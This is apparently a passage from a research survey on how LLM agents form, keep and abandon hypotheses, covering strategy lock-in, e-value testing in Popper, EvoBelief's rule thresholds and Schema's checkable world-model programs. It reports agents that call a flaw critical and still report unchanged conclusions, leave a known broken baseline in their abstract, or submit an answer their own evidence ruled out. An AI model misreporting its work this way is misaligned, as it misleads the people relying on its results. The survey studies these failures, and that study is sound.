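These percentages describe whether agents succeeded, not how they treated evidence, and the annotated records all came from one harness. The two harnesses compared were also very similar. They differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions, and both cut older messages to 100 characters when the context was full. The 1.5% therefore doesn't establish a limit on what a harness can do. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the choice of harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score.

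### Default strategies in long projects

An agent that works for hours can test a whole approach many times. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train a small language model, which means training it further to do better on a given benchmark. The agents had ten hours and one graphics processor. Lim and colleagues distinguished the strategy (the training algorithm, the data source and the sequence of stages) from its execution, which includes settings, data formats and bug fixes.

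The agents executed their strategies well but changed them in only 74 (2.1%) of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next. The starting strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. In 72% of cases, Claude Code began by retraining all of the model's parameters, while in 90% of cases, Codex CLI began with a method that trains only a small part of them.

A low rate of strategy change can indicate lock-in only if the strategy is failing. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, final scores stayed close to zero, yet no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of steps.

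To find out what was missing, Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed problems on request. Its average score across three benchmarks rose from 33% to 49%, but the main agent kept the same strategy. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the journal showed that the current method had stopped helping, and the second agent repeatedly suggested reinforcement learning. The main agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it.

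This agent had noticed the evidence, recorded it and prepared an alternative, so neither poor memory nor a lack of ideas explains why it stuck with its strategy. A strategy isn't quite a hypothesis in this report's sense, but sticking with one implies a prediction that further adjustments will help, and the evidence in the agent's journal contradicted that prediction.

In another experiment, Lim and colleagues copied a run partway through and told the copy to switch to a strategy they named. With the same remaining budget, the copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its strategy every time. Human review before training didn't prevent lock-in either. On AIME 2025, a reviewer persuaded the agent to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning, and the agent then stuck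 to that plan just as firmly, repeating attempts listed as failures in its journal.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which some agents began with a record of dead-end work in their context. The comparisons suggest that such work can keep an agent on an unproductive path, and that the extra context length doesn't fully explain this. In one example from the same experiments, one agent started with a wrong hypothesis from the user and another started with none. Both opened documents containing counter-evidence, but they gave different answers.

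*TrainExplorer* (2026) separates planning a training strategy from executing it and reports that this reduces strategy lock-in. It too measures lock-in by how often the strategy changes between runs, which counts pointless changes along with useful ones.

### Research agents and their early conclusions

In open-ended research, an agent also has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agent's results on both questions and rejected them.

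One question was about controlling the personas of language models. The agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but after some positive results with the first, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. This fits the definition of lock-in well, since the agent had time to test the other methods and no evidence against them.

The other question was how to detect a change in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. It then spent the remaining days arguing in a paper that no such detector could exist. Automated reviewers recommended rejection in ten successive rounds, and the agent responded by adding caveats.

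So the agent gave up its first hypotheses too easily and then held on to the negative conclusion it had drawn from their failure. The task may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and not allowing the agent to abstain. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the problem lock-in, a lack of creativity or poor judgement. In the persona project, however, the agent ran a test that overturned its paper's main claim, and it accepted the result.

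Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. The model's paper had many of the same weaknesses, but the model spent most of its budget moving from one hypothesis to another before developing any of them. With only three main runs, it is hard to know which pattern is typical.

In a larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned published papers into 100 research tasks and ran eight combinations of model and harness on each. A separate agent then read the reasoning, code, data and reports from all 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

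In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In one project, on forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems, the agent found that its baseline for comparison was broken. Fixing it would have taken one line of code, but the agent left it broken and opened its abstract with the comparison. In 60.8% of runs, the agent left contradictory evidence unaddressed.

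Failures to consider any alternative seem to be less common. Judging by Fei and colleagues' totals, about a quarter of runs had frame-lock, their term for when the agent stays within a narrow range of hypotheses. Three types of failure to change plan, including anchoring to a failed approach, together occurred about 390 times across the 800 runs.

The high percentages should be treated with some caution. The judging agent had to cover every stage of each project in depth, and a program sent back reports that weren't detailed enough, which may have encouraged it to find faults. The judging agent agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels that depend on judging an agent's self-awareness, including the one behind the 82.5% figure. Their data also can't separate the effects of the models from those of the harnesses, because they ran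 each model in only one harness, and six of the eight in the same one. They attribute the problem to the models because it appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness.

### When keeping the hypothesis is reasonable

An agent shouldn't drop a well-supported hypothesis because of one odd result. Measurements are noisy, simulations are approximate, and the agent may have misread the screen. The original hypothesis can still be more likely than its rival after one failure, as with the chest key that sometimes jams, but the agent has to lower its confidence in that hypothesis after each failure.

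This defence doesn't work for the unused solutions, because they were complete and correct, and the agent could have opened the file in a single step. An agent that never mentions an observation also can't have weighed it and found it unreliable.

The defence may apply to some of the unresolved contradictions that Ríos-García and colleagues counted, because their annotation doesn't record how strong each contradiction was, and some of their tasks used a real microscope. It fails for the isopropyl ester because, although a simulation can easily get a signal's position slightly wrong, the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the proposed structure.

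Training runs are noisy too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6's final scores had a standard deviation of almost ten points across repeated runs. The 17.44-point gain from switching strategy was measured on this benchmark in a single copied run, so part of it could be luck. Noise explains much less well why an agent would accept 22 suggestions of one kind and refuse all 21 of another, or reaffirm its strategy after recording a plateau in its own journal.

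In the most common failure Fei and colleagues found, the agent called the flaw critical in its review but did not change its conclusion. If the judging agent read those reviews correctly, doubt about the evidence can't explain why the conclusion stayed the same.

A record of the agent's beliefs would make such cases easier to judge. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that logs each change in its beliefs and the evidence for it. Over three research tasks, every hypothesis it initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended as "supported". The agent may have judged well, or it may have tested these hypotheses too leniently. If its initial probabilities were accurate and averaged 0.8, about one in five of the hypotheses should have failed.

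The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had the opposite problem at the start of their projects. They treated weak tests as decisive and dropped ideas that the original researchers considered reasonable. More tolerance for a bad result would have helped them at that stage, but not later, when one reviewer after another rejected the paper.

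## Rules for rejecting, narrowing and trusting a hypothesis

The research agent that Kirgis and colleagues observed dropped six ideas after weak tests and then kept its final conclusion through ten rejections. Each time, the agent decided how much the evidence counted. Several systems use a rule for part of that decision, setting in advance how much evidence a hypothesis needs before the agent may rely on it. In some systems, the rule also specifies when the agent must give up the hypothesis.

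### From a broad claim to a series of tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Popper, a system for checking claims written in plain language, such as the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses rather than prove them.

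Popper tries to refute the opposite of the claim, called the null hypothesis. Here the null is that ZAP70 has no such effect. If so, narrower statements should also hold, for example that ZAP70's activity is unrelated to that of other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. Popper tests such statements in rounds:

1. A language-model agent proposes a consequence of the null that data could contradict. It sees earlier results and the names of the available tables and columns but not the data, so it can't pick a test because it knows how the test will come out.
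2. A language model rates how strongly the null implies this consequence, and Popper discards proposals with low ratings.
3. A second agent writes and runs code for the test. It returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the consequence holds.
4. Popper adds the result to its total evidence against the null. It accepts the claim if the total is high enough, and otherwise starts another round until it reaches its limit of three or five tests.

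Popper either accepts a claim or leaves it unconfirmed, but doesn't propose a better one, which may be one reason for its mixed scores against EpiCompass. Also, accepting a claim means only that the data contradict "no relation". In LS20, an agent could refute the idea that the white plus has no effect on the goal, and both the item explanation and the switch explanation would pass.

### E-values

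An agent that keeps running tests until one succeeds will eventually succeed by chance. Ordinary significance tests assume a plan fixed in advance. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that checking the data along the way, or collecting more after an unclear result, invalidates the tests' error limit unless the analyst corrects for it. Popper avoids this problem with e-values, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 if the null is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares an e-value to a gambler's winnings from betting against the null in a game that is fair if the null is true.

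For example, the null hypothesis for the chest key that sometimes jams is that the lock hasn't changed, so the key still fails one time in four. An agent starts with one point and bets all its points on each try that the key will fail. A fair bet returns four points per point staked if the key fails and nothing if it works, so the average return under the null is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1. If the key fails twice in a row, the agent has 16 points.

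If the null is true, the chance of ever reaching 1/α points is at most α. To keep false alarms to 10%, the agent rejects the null at 10 points, which takes two failures. A good key has a 1/16 (6.25%) chance of failing twice in a row, which is within the limit. The agent can check its total after every try and stop at any time, because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average.

Popper converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula

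e = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and multiplies the results. In the ZAP70 example, the printed totals fit κ = 0.5:

| Round | What the test looks for | p-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZAP70 binds to proteins in the pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ZAP70's activity correlates with the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's | Test failed to run | – |
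| 4 | Rare ZAP70 mutations go with related immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

(Multiplying the three e-values gives about 61, so Popper seems to have counted the failed test as a factor of 0.5. Either total is above 10.)

The second test may count against the null even when the null is true, because the null doesn't strictly imply that the correlation is zero. Two genes that are active mainly in immune cells would correlate across tissues whether or not one regulates the other.

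### How well the error limit held

Huang and colleagues tested Popper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on claims from published research (DiscoveryBench) and on claims about which genes regulate two immune signals. They made false claims by shuffling the columns of the data, which removes any real relation, and set the limit for false acceptances at 10%. The table gives results for DiscoveryBench and for interleukin-2:

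| Method | False claims accepted, DiscoveryBench | False claims accepted, interleukin-2 | True claims accepted, DiscoveryBench | True claims accepted, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Popper without the relevance rating | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| Popper with Fisher's combined test | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| ReAct | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

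Fisher's test, which combines p-values, assumes the tests are independent and doesn't account for stopping early. Replacing it with e-values reduced Popper's false acceptances to about the intended rate, but Popper then missed around four in ten true claims. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as Popper on the interleukin-2 claims and took almost ten times as long, but the group was too small for a moderate difference in performance to show.

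Running Popper on shuffled data tests whether it finds relations where none exist. It doesn't test how often Popper accepts a wrong explanation of a real correlation, a mistake the second ZAP70 test could lead to. That mistake is more relevant to an agent in a game, since a locked-in agent has usually noticed a real regularity and misunderstood it.

The limit also depends on the language model. Popper accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims with Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with 3% with o1. The e-value formula was the same, but its result depends on the p-values and implications it is given. In 128 failures Huang and colleagues examined, the most common cause was misreading a p-value (36%), and in 17% the null did not imply the tested statement.

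Limiting the chance of accepting each false claim doesn't ensure that most accepted claims are true. Huang and colleagues point out that if 90% of the tested claims are false and Popper accepts 5% of those, over 30% of the accepted claims may be false, assuming it accepts every true claim. If Popper instead accepts 10% of false claims and 60% of true ones, which are roughly its measured rates, 60% of the accepted claims would be false. The same problem applies to the chest key. An agent that began with a 10% belief in a changed lock should be only 64% sure after the two failures that bring its bet to 16 points.

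*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* notes that e-values correct for looking repeatedly but not for looking in many places. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to limit the share of reported findings that are false, which would suit an agent that proposes many hypotheses.

### Rules with conditions, and ways to lose them

A single verdict on a hypothesis suits a fixed dataset, but an environment can change, and a rule may hold only in some situations. EvoBelief, a system released in October 2026, therefore stores each hypothesis as a prediction of what follows if the agent takes a given action under a given condition. One such rule from ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, is that the agent can cool an object with the fridge if it is holding the object and standing at the open fridge.

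EvoBelief formed this rule while working with bread, found support for it with lettuce, and then applied it to a mug. An agent without the rule tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, got the reply "Nothing happens", and did not finish the task within its 50 decisions. With the rule, the agent walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

In EvoBelief, the language model predicts the outcome of each action before the agent takes it. EvoBelief forms one or more hypotheses when a prediction fails or when the answer to an open question would change the agent's next move. It gathers evidence from ordinary play and, in some environments, from experiments. Before an experiment, it decides which results would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. The result is inconclusive if the condition being tested did not visibly hold or the outcome was unclear.

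According to *EvoBelief*, an outcome that every rival hypothesis predicted supports none of them. This rule prevents the kind of false confidence seen in the agent that became 97% confident after five uninformative successes, as long as the relevant rival is among the hypotheses listed.

Program code, not the language model, decides when a rule may guide predictions and plans. A rule that carries over between episodes needs support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects. At least one piece of support must come from a decision that the hypothesis didn't influence. The observation that first suggested the hypothesis doesn't count, and several readings from one experiment count as a single test.

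When a counterexample appears, EvoBelief first narrows the rule to the situations the remaining evidence covers. If that evidence no longer meets the thresholds, EvoBelief demotes the rule, which can't guide actions again until it gains new support. It retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave no support for it.

### One rule before and after a hidden change

The MiniGrid tests show this process in a changing environment. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the switch. In one version, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty.

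In episode 5 of one run, an experiment validated the rule that toggling the door while holding the blue key opens it. The rule didn't include whether the door was already open, and EvoBelief retired it within three decisions. In episode 6, EvoBelief validated a replacement that required the door to be locked. The new rule also had an unnecessary condition about where the other keys lay, but it guided every plan through episode 20.

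The rule then failed at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22. After these failures in two different episodes, EvoBelief stopped counting the evidence from before the switch. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, using experiments and the language model's own choices, and EvoBelief validated the rule for the green key in episode 26. A locked-in agent would have kept trying the blue key, which had worked in 14 episodes.

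### What the learned rules add

The main control, called Frozen World Model, uses the same language model to choose actions and predict outcomes but learns no rules. The language model's weights stay fixed in both systems. The table shows success rates without a memory of earlier episodes, other than EvoBelief's own rules:

| Benchmark | Language model | Frozen control | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
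| ALFWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 64.4% |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 71.1% |
| MiniGrid, easier version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniGrid, two harder versions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 69.6% |

The harder MiniGrid versions favor EvoBelief because they contain a step that the language model doesn't expect, and the control has to rediscover it within 24 steps in every episode. The easier version is a fairer comparison, and EvoBelief still gained more than 30 points there.

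In the household and laboratory tasks, other systems come closer to EvoBelief when they have a memory of past transitions. WorldEvolver, like EvoBelief, updates its world model when predictions fail, but it doesn't use EvoBelief's thresholds. When both systems had the memory, EvoBelief led by 4 to 10 points, but only one of the four differences was statistically significant.

The source of the gain also varies. In one ALFWorld setting, validated rules guided 707 actions and the agent ran no experiments. In one ScienceWorld setting, they guided 14 actions, while the agent spent 424 steps on experiments. On MiniGrid, EvoBelief succeeded in 57.1% of episodes even when it could not act on its validated rules, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same episodes, because it was already finding the right key and opening the door while experimenting. In another set of episodes, its success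 rate fell to 0.4% when it could not run experiments.

Removing the requirement for independent support made almost no difference on MiniGrid (68.3% against 69.6%), and *EvoBelief* reports this as a null result. MiniGrid is deterministic, so one clean observation is strong evidence. The results support forming explicit rules and testing them, but they don't show that the thresholds help.

The tests in DiscoveryWorld, a simulation of scientific research, compare EvoBelief with other agents, not with the frozen control. One task family, Reactor Lab, requires the agent to find how a reactor's frequency depends on a property of its crystal. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 tasks at the normal level and 7 of 12 at the harder one, while three other agents completed none. In one task, it fitted a straight line to its measurements and predicted 3,309.5 Hz for a crystal it had not tried.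 The reactor then started at 3,310 Hz.

EvoBelief's version for these tasks includes code that fits laws to measurements, so its lead over general-purpose agents doesn't come from its rules for accepting hypotheses alone. It failed seven tasks, including all five in which random background radiation obscured the relevant property.

### A registry of beliefs

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, published in July 2026 in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, leaves more to the language model than EvoBelief, which counts evidence in code. Each hypothesis has a registry entry with a probability that the agent assigns and a log that nobody can overwrite. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis "supported" at 0.8 or above and "refuted" at 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it shelves the hypothesis and gives a reason.

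The agent used this protocol to work out which crystal structures a fixed simulation model prefers for families of compounds, and why. In one task, it assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on electron arrangements, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It refined the explanation and assigned the new version 0.58, which later fell to 0.18. Both refutations remain in the log, so a later reader can see what the agent ruled out and on what evidence.

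However, the agent chooses the new probability itself and also certifies that its evidence is sound, so an overconfident agent can meet the threshold by stating a high number. Hypotheses that merged several earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* suggests using an independent auditor or, where possible, automated checks, such as replaying the recorded history against a hypothesis.

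How fully the agent used the protocol depended heavily on the language model, with three runs each:

| Language model | Hypotheses per run | Longest chain of revisions (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis or shelved it, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results as evidence. The registry therefore couldn't use them to update any belief, so the protocol alone doesn't fix an agent that overlooks evidence. These figures measure activity rather than accuracy, since a model could propose many hypotheses, revise them often and still end with a wrong one.

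### A confidence level for stopping

SciGame, the benchmark with original and altered scientific laws, uses the agent's stated confidence to decide when experiments end. In the version where the agent chooses its own experiments, Zhao and colleagues require at least two hypotheses with confidences that add up to 1. The agent may run another experiment only while every confidence is below a threshold τ, and it may submit an answer only once its chosen hypothesis reaches τ. An answer that breaks this rule counts as a failure, even if it is accurate.

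The rule works well if confidence matches accuracy, but it can enforce lock-in if the agent is overconfident. With a threshold of 95%, for example, the agent that reached 97% from five uninformative successes would have to stop, although it had a 50% chance of being right. An underconfident agent would keep running experiments it no longer needs. Because the confidences add up to 1, ruling out one wrong hypothesis can also push another wrong one past the threshold. Zhao and colleagues don't assume that the stated confidences are accurate.

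Choosing experiments and stopping times helped strong models and hurt some weaker ones. The table shows how often their formulas for the altered versions of recent laws predicted new cases within tolerance:

| Language model | Four preset observations | Own experiments and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 11.1% | 9.7% |

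GPT-6 Astra had solved 30.6% of these tasks after eight experiments, so a fixed limit of eight would have prevented most of its eventual successes. Its confidence was evidently accurate enough to keep it experimenting when it needed more data.

Terra's drop may have come from stopping too early or from choosing uninformative experiments. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a hypothesis that reached the threshold was right. Some models may also have trouble with the procedure itself. When Qwen3.6 Plus received both candidate formulas for a historical law in its original form, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs with no data and in 1.7% of runs where it did its own experiments. Misleading evidence is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

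A confidence threshold also doesn't limit how many observations an agent makes. Most runs stopped after one or two, but one GPT-6 Astra run made 485. Successful runs averaged 1.3 to 2.5 observations, while failed runs averaged 7 to 20 and accounted for 96% of this version's cost. Part of that gap reflects task difficulty, because the averages include easy tasks in which the agent receives both formulas and often needs only one experiment.

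### The price of fixed rules

Strict rules make it slower to accept true hypotheses as well as false ones. With κ = 0.5 and a 10% limit, Popper accepts a claim after a single test only if the p-value is 0.0025 or lower, whereas an ordinary test would require 0.1 or lower. Any p-value above 0.25 reduces the accumulated evidence for the claim. If the first test gives a p-value of 1, the second must give about 0.0006 or lower for Popper to accept the claim. Huang and colleagues found that Popper accepted more true claims as they raised the maximum number of tests, while false acceptances stayed under control.

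In a game, extra tests use up moves. EvoBelief used about four of the 24 steps in an average MiniGrid episode for experiments, and it could reuse what it learned over 40 episodes. In Reactor Lab, it could use up to 208 of its 320 actions for experiments. An ARC-AGI-3 game may have only six levels, which leaves less time to make up for the moves used on tests.

If each level counted as an episode, EvoBelief's thresholds would have kept Opus 4.7's click theory in KA59 from becoming a validated rule after level 1. The theory would have needed new support on level 2, where it failed. But a correct theory would have had to wait too. The thresholds control which rules the system stores and uses, not what the model assumes in its reasoning. When no validated rule applies, EvoBelief follows the language model's choice, so Opus 4.7 could still have kept clicking on the targets.

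A rejection rule can also discard a correct hypothesis too soon. In a pilot on another DiscoveryWorld task, where seeds grow only with certain soil nutrients, EvoBelief rejected a correct rule because nothing had grown, although growth also requires a seed in the soil. EvoBelief completed none of the pilot's six tasks. The revised version counts missing growth as a counterexample only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. It completed 9 of 12 new tasks at the normal level, compared with 6 for the best other agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The designers found this condition by studying the failures, but an agent in an unfamiliar game would have to find such conditions itself.

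The designers also choose the thresholds by hand. *EvoBelief* reports that its thresholds were fixed before the benchmark runs and never tuned on the results. That rules out one kind of bias, but the thresholds may still be wrong for another environment. Counting failures works especially badly when actions sometimes fail by chance. Suppose two failures in different episodes are enough to discard a rule, and a good key jams one time in four. If the agent tries the key once per episode, it has about a 76% chance of discarding a correct rule within ten episodes. *EvoBelief* acknowledges that environments with chance effects need statistical tests instead of counts. An e-value could replace the count, with "the key works three times in four" as the null hypothesis, but the designer would still have to choose the error limit and know how often a good key jams.

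## Writing the explanation as a program that can be checked

In EvoBelief, code counts the evidence for each rule, but a language model still makes the predictions. Several other systems have the agent write its whole world model as a program, so that running the program produces the predictions.

A rule written in prose can leave many details unspecified. Suppose an agent playing LS20 notes that yellow stations refill its energy. The note doesn't specify whether a station disappears after use, so the agent can treat either outcome as consistent with it. A program that predicts the next screen has to draw either a station or bare floor in that spot. If it draws a station and the game shows bare floor, a simple comparison of the two screens reveals the error, even if the agent would have missed it.

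Writing the explanation as a program also keeps its errors on record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write that a spectrum ruled out its proposed isopropyl ester, then blame the simulation and submit the ester anyway. If a harness reruns the agent's program on the full history, the same prediction fails every time until the agent changes the program.

An agent can still protect a program from contradictory evidence by adding exceptions. In the extreme case, the program only replays the stored history, so it reproduces every past observation but predicts nothing new. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* is therefore repeatedly prompted to replace special cases with simpler shared rules. It is also supposed to make its moves through a tool that stops at the first wrong prediction, but it can bypass the tool.

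### How Schema works

In Schema, Zeng and colleagues build the whole harness around such a program. The program P receives its own internal state zₜ, the current observation oₜ and an action aₜ. It returns a predicted observation and an updated internal state:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The internal state stores facts that the screen may not show, such as which of two characters the player controls. The agent writes all of P, including the part that turns a grid of colours into objects. It has four operations to work with:

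1. **Hypothesize.** The agent writes or revises P.
2. **Certify.** The harness replays the recorded actions through P and collects the steps that P gets wrong in a mismatch set, M(P, Hₜ) = {i < t : ôᵢ₊₁ ≠ oᵢ₊₁}. If the set is empty, P is consistent with the history. Otherwise, the agent sees what P predicted at each of these steps and what actually happened.
3. **Plan.** The harness feeds P's predictions back into P, which lets the agent search through simulated moves without using any real ones. The agent can search for a way to complete the level or for a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
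4. **Act.** The agent commits to a sequence of moves. The harness makes them one at a time and compares each result with P's prediction. At the first wrong prediction, it drops the remaining moves and returns the unexpected result to the agent.

The agent decides when to use these operations, and it doesn't have to repair P after a mismatch. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent won the mirror game AR25 with a full score, although its final program still got one of 268 transitions wrong.

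### One mismatch in LS20

On level 3 of LS20, the agent's program had no rule for the tile that changes the key's colour. It still reproduced all 138 recorded transitions, because the agent had never touched that tile. On the next move the program predicted that the key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The harness dropped the rest of the plan and reported the misprediction.

A replay then showed 138 of 139 transitions correct and listed the exception. The agent added a rule for the tile, and the next replay showed all 139 correct. A search inside the revised program found a 15-step route to the goal after examining 795 distinct simulated states.

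At least two rules would have repaired the program. The tile might turn any key blue, or it might move the key to the next colour in a cycle. With only one colour change on record, both rules score 139 of 139. They predict different results for a second touch, but the replay gives the agent no reason to touch the tile again.

### Results on three benchmarks

On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses for their own models. These harnesses also let the model keep notes and run code, so an agent using them could write a world model but did not have to.

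| Language model | RHAE, coding harness | RHAE, Schema | Games won, Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |

With Fable 5, Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Some models may have seen these public games in training.

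On the 21 public DiG-bench games, the comparison was with a basic harness that has no coding tools. GPT-6 Astra played every game three times at each effort level:

| Reasoning effort | Games won, basic harness | Games won, Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema won all 21 games in one of its three runs at maximum effort. Its lead over the basic harness shrank from almost 11 games at medium effort to about two at maximum effort, so a model that reasons for longer seems to get much of the same benefit without Schema. Most of Schema's additional wins were in the six easier of the seven difficulty tiers, although Zeng and colleagues write that the gains come from the hardest games. Over all nine runs, Schema won 53 more games than the basic harness, 41 of them in those six tiers. In the hardest tier, it won 17 of 27 attempts, compared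 with 5 for the basic harness.

MazeBench is a much longer task, set in a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. In one 36-hour run with GPT-6 Astra, Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. The medians for the 50 best human players were 29 gems and 137 rooms, although several collected about 80 gems. The same model in Codex had collected 23 gems when its run ended after 20,673 actions. Schema had 30 at that point.

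The MazeBench run also shows how a program can serve as memory. After about 2,600 actions, the agent learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. Almost 25,000 actions later, it added the layout of a new room to its program and used the same movement code to plan a 38-move route to a gem. The program predicted every move correctly, even though the harness had compacted the agent's context at least 35 times since the discovery. Some of Schema's advantage may therefore come from better memory rather than from exposing wrong hypotheses.

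### What the ablation shows

Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of Schema with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games that take people the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game:

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without replay of the history | 62.3% |
| Without search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without step-by-step verification | 52.4% |

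The differences between versions may be partly chance. In the main evaluation, full Schema with the same model averaged 84.8% on these ten games, 12 points more than in the ablation. The action limit can't explain that gap, because Schema reached its last completed level in well under 2,000 actions in every game. If two sets of runs of the full system can differ by 12 points, the 11-point loss without replay is weak evidence that replay helps. The 21-point loss without step-by-step verification is stronger evidence that verification helps.

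One run on level 2 of LS20 shows how that loss can happen. The agent assumed that energy stations are reusable and committed to a 43-move plan that returned to a station it had already used. The first move exposed the mistake, because the program predicted that the station would remain but the game showed bare floor. Without step-by-step verification, the harness made the other 42 moves anyway, and the player ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a wrong prediction in the same plan.

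The agent had no chance to react during the plan, so these wasted moves only look like lock-in in a replay. It corrected the rule about stations once the plan had ended. Stopping at the first mismatch helps mainly by getting the evidence to the agent in time, and it may help less when an agent has seen the evidence and still keeps its hypothesis.

Replaying the full history also keeps an agent from accepting a revision that fixes one problem but breaks predictions that were already correct. In AR25, an agent without this check revised its program to fix a problem on level 3. The new version got only one of 16 transitions from level 1 right, while the old version had got all 16 right. An agent that checked its program against only its latest observations could keep replacing one wrong rule with another.

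Some of the benefit comes from more efficient planning, which has little to do with lock-in. On level 5 of LS20, an agent without the search tool had a program that passed all 252 checks, but it planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for full Schema. It had found the rules but used them inefficiently, which RHAE also penalises.

### Code without checks

The unverified program scored slightly lower than prose notes in this ablation, which suggests that writing code doesn't help much unless something checks it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* supports this with a larger comparison on all 25 public games. Four versions of one agent could all run code, but they had different instructions:

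| Model and effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program but not checking it lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with replay always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used roughly two to three times as much computation as the text version. It also included templates and other tools, so replay may not account for all of the improvement. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every public level.

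Replay also didn't prevent agents from getting stuck. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the version with replay scored 4.8% on the game R11L, while the text version scored 90.6%. In a run that the study discarded for technical reasons, an agent with replay spent 1,008 actions on the first level of SK48, which has a human baseline of 61. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes these failures as tunnel vision. After repeated failures on a level, a later version of the agent received a prompt to look for overlooked evidence and form a new hypothesis. It scored 82.0%, up from 74.8%, but its game client was also faster, so the prompt's own effect is unknown.

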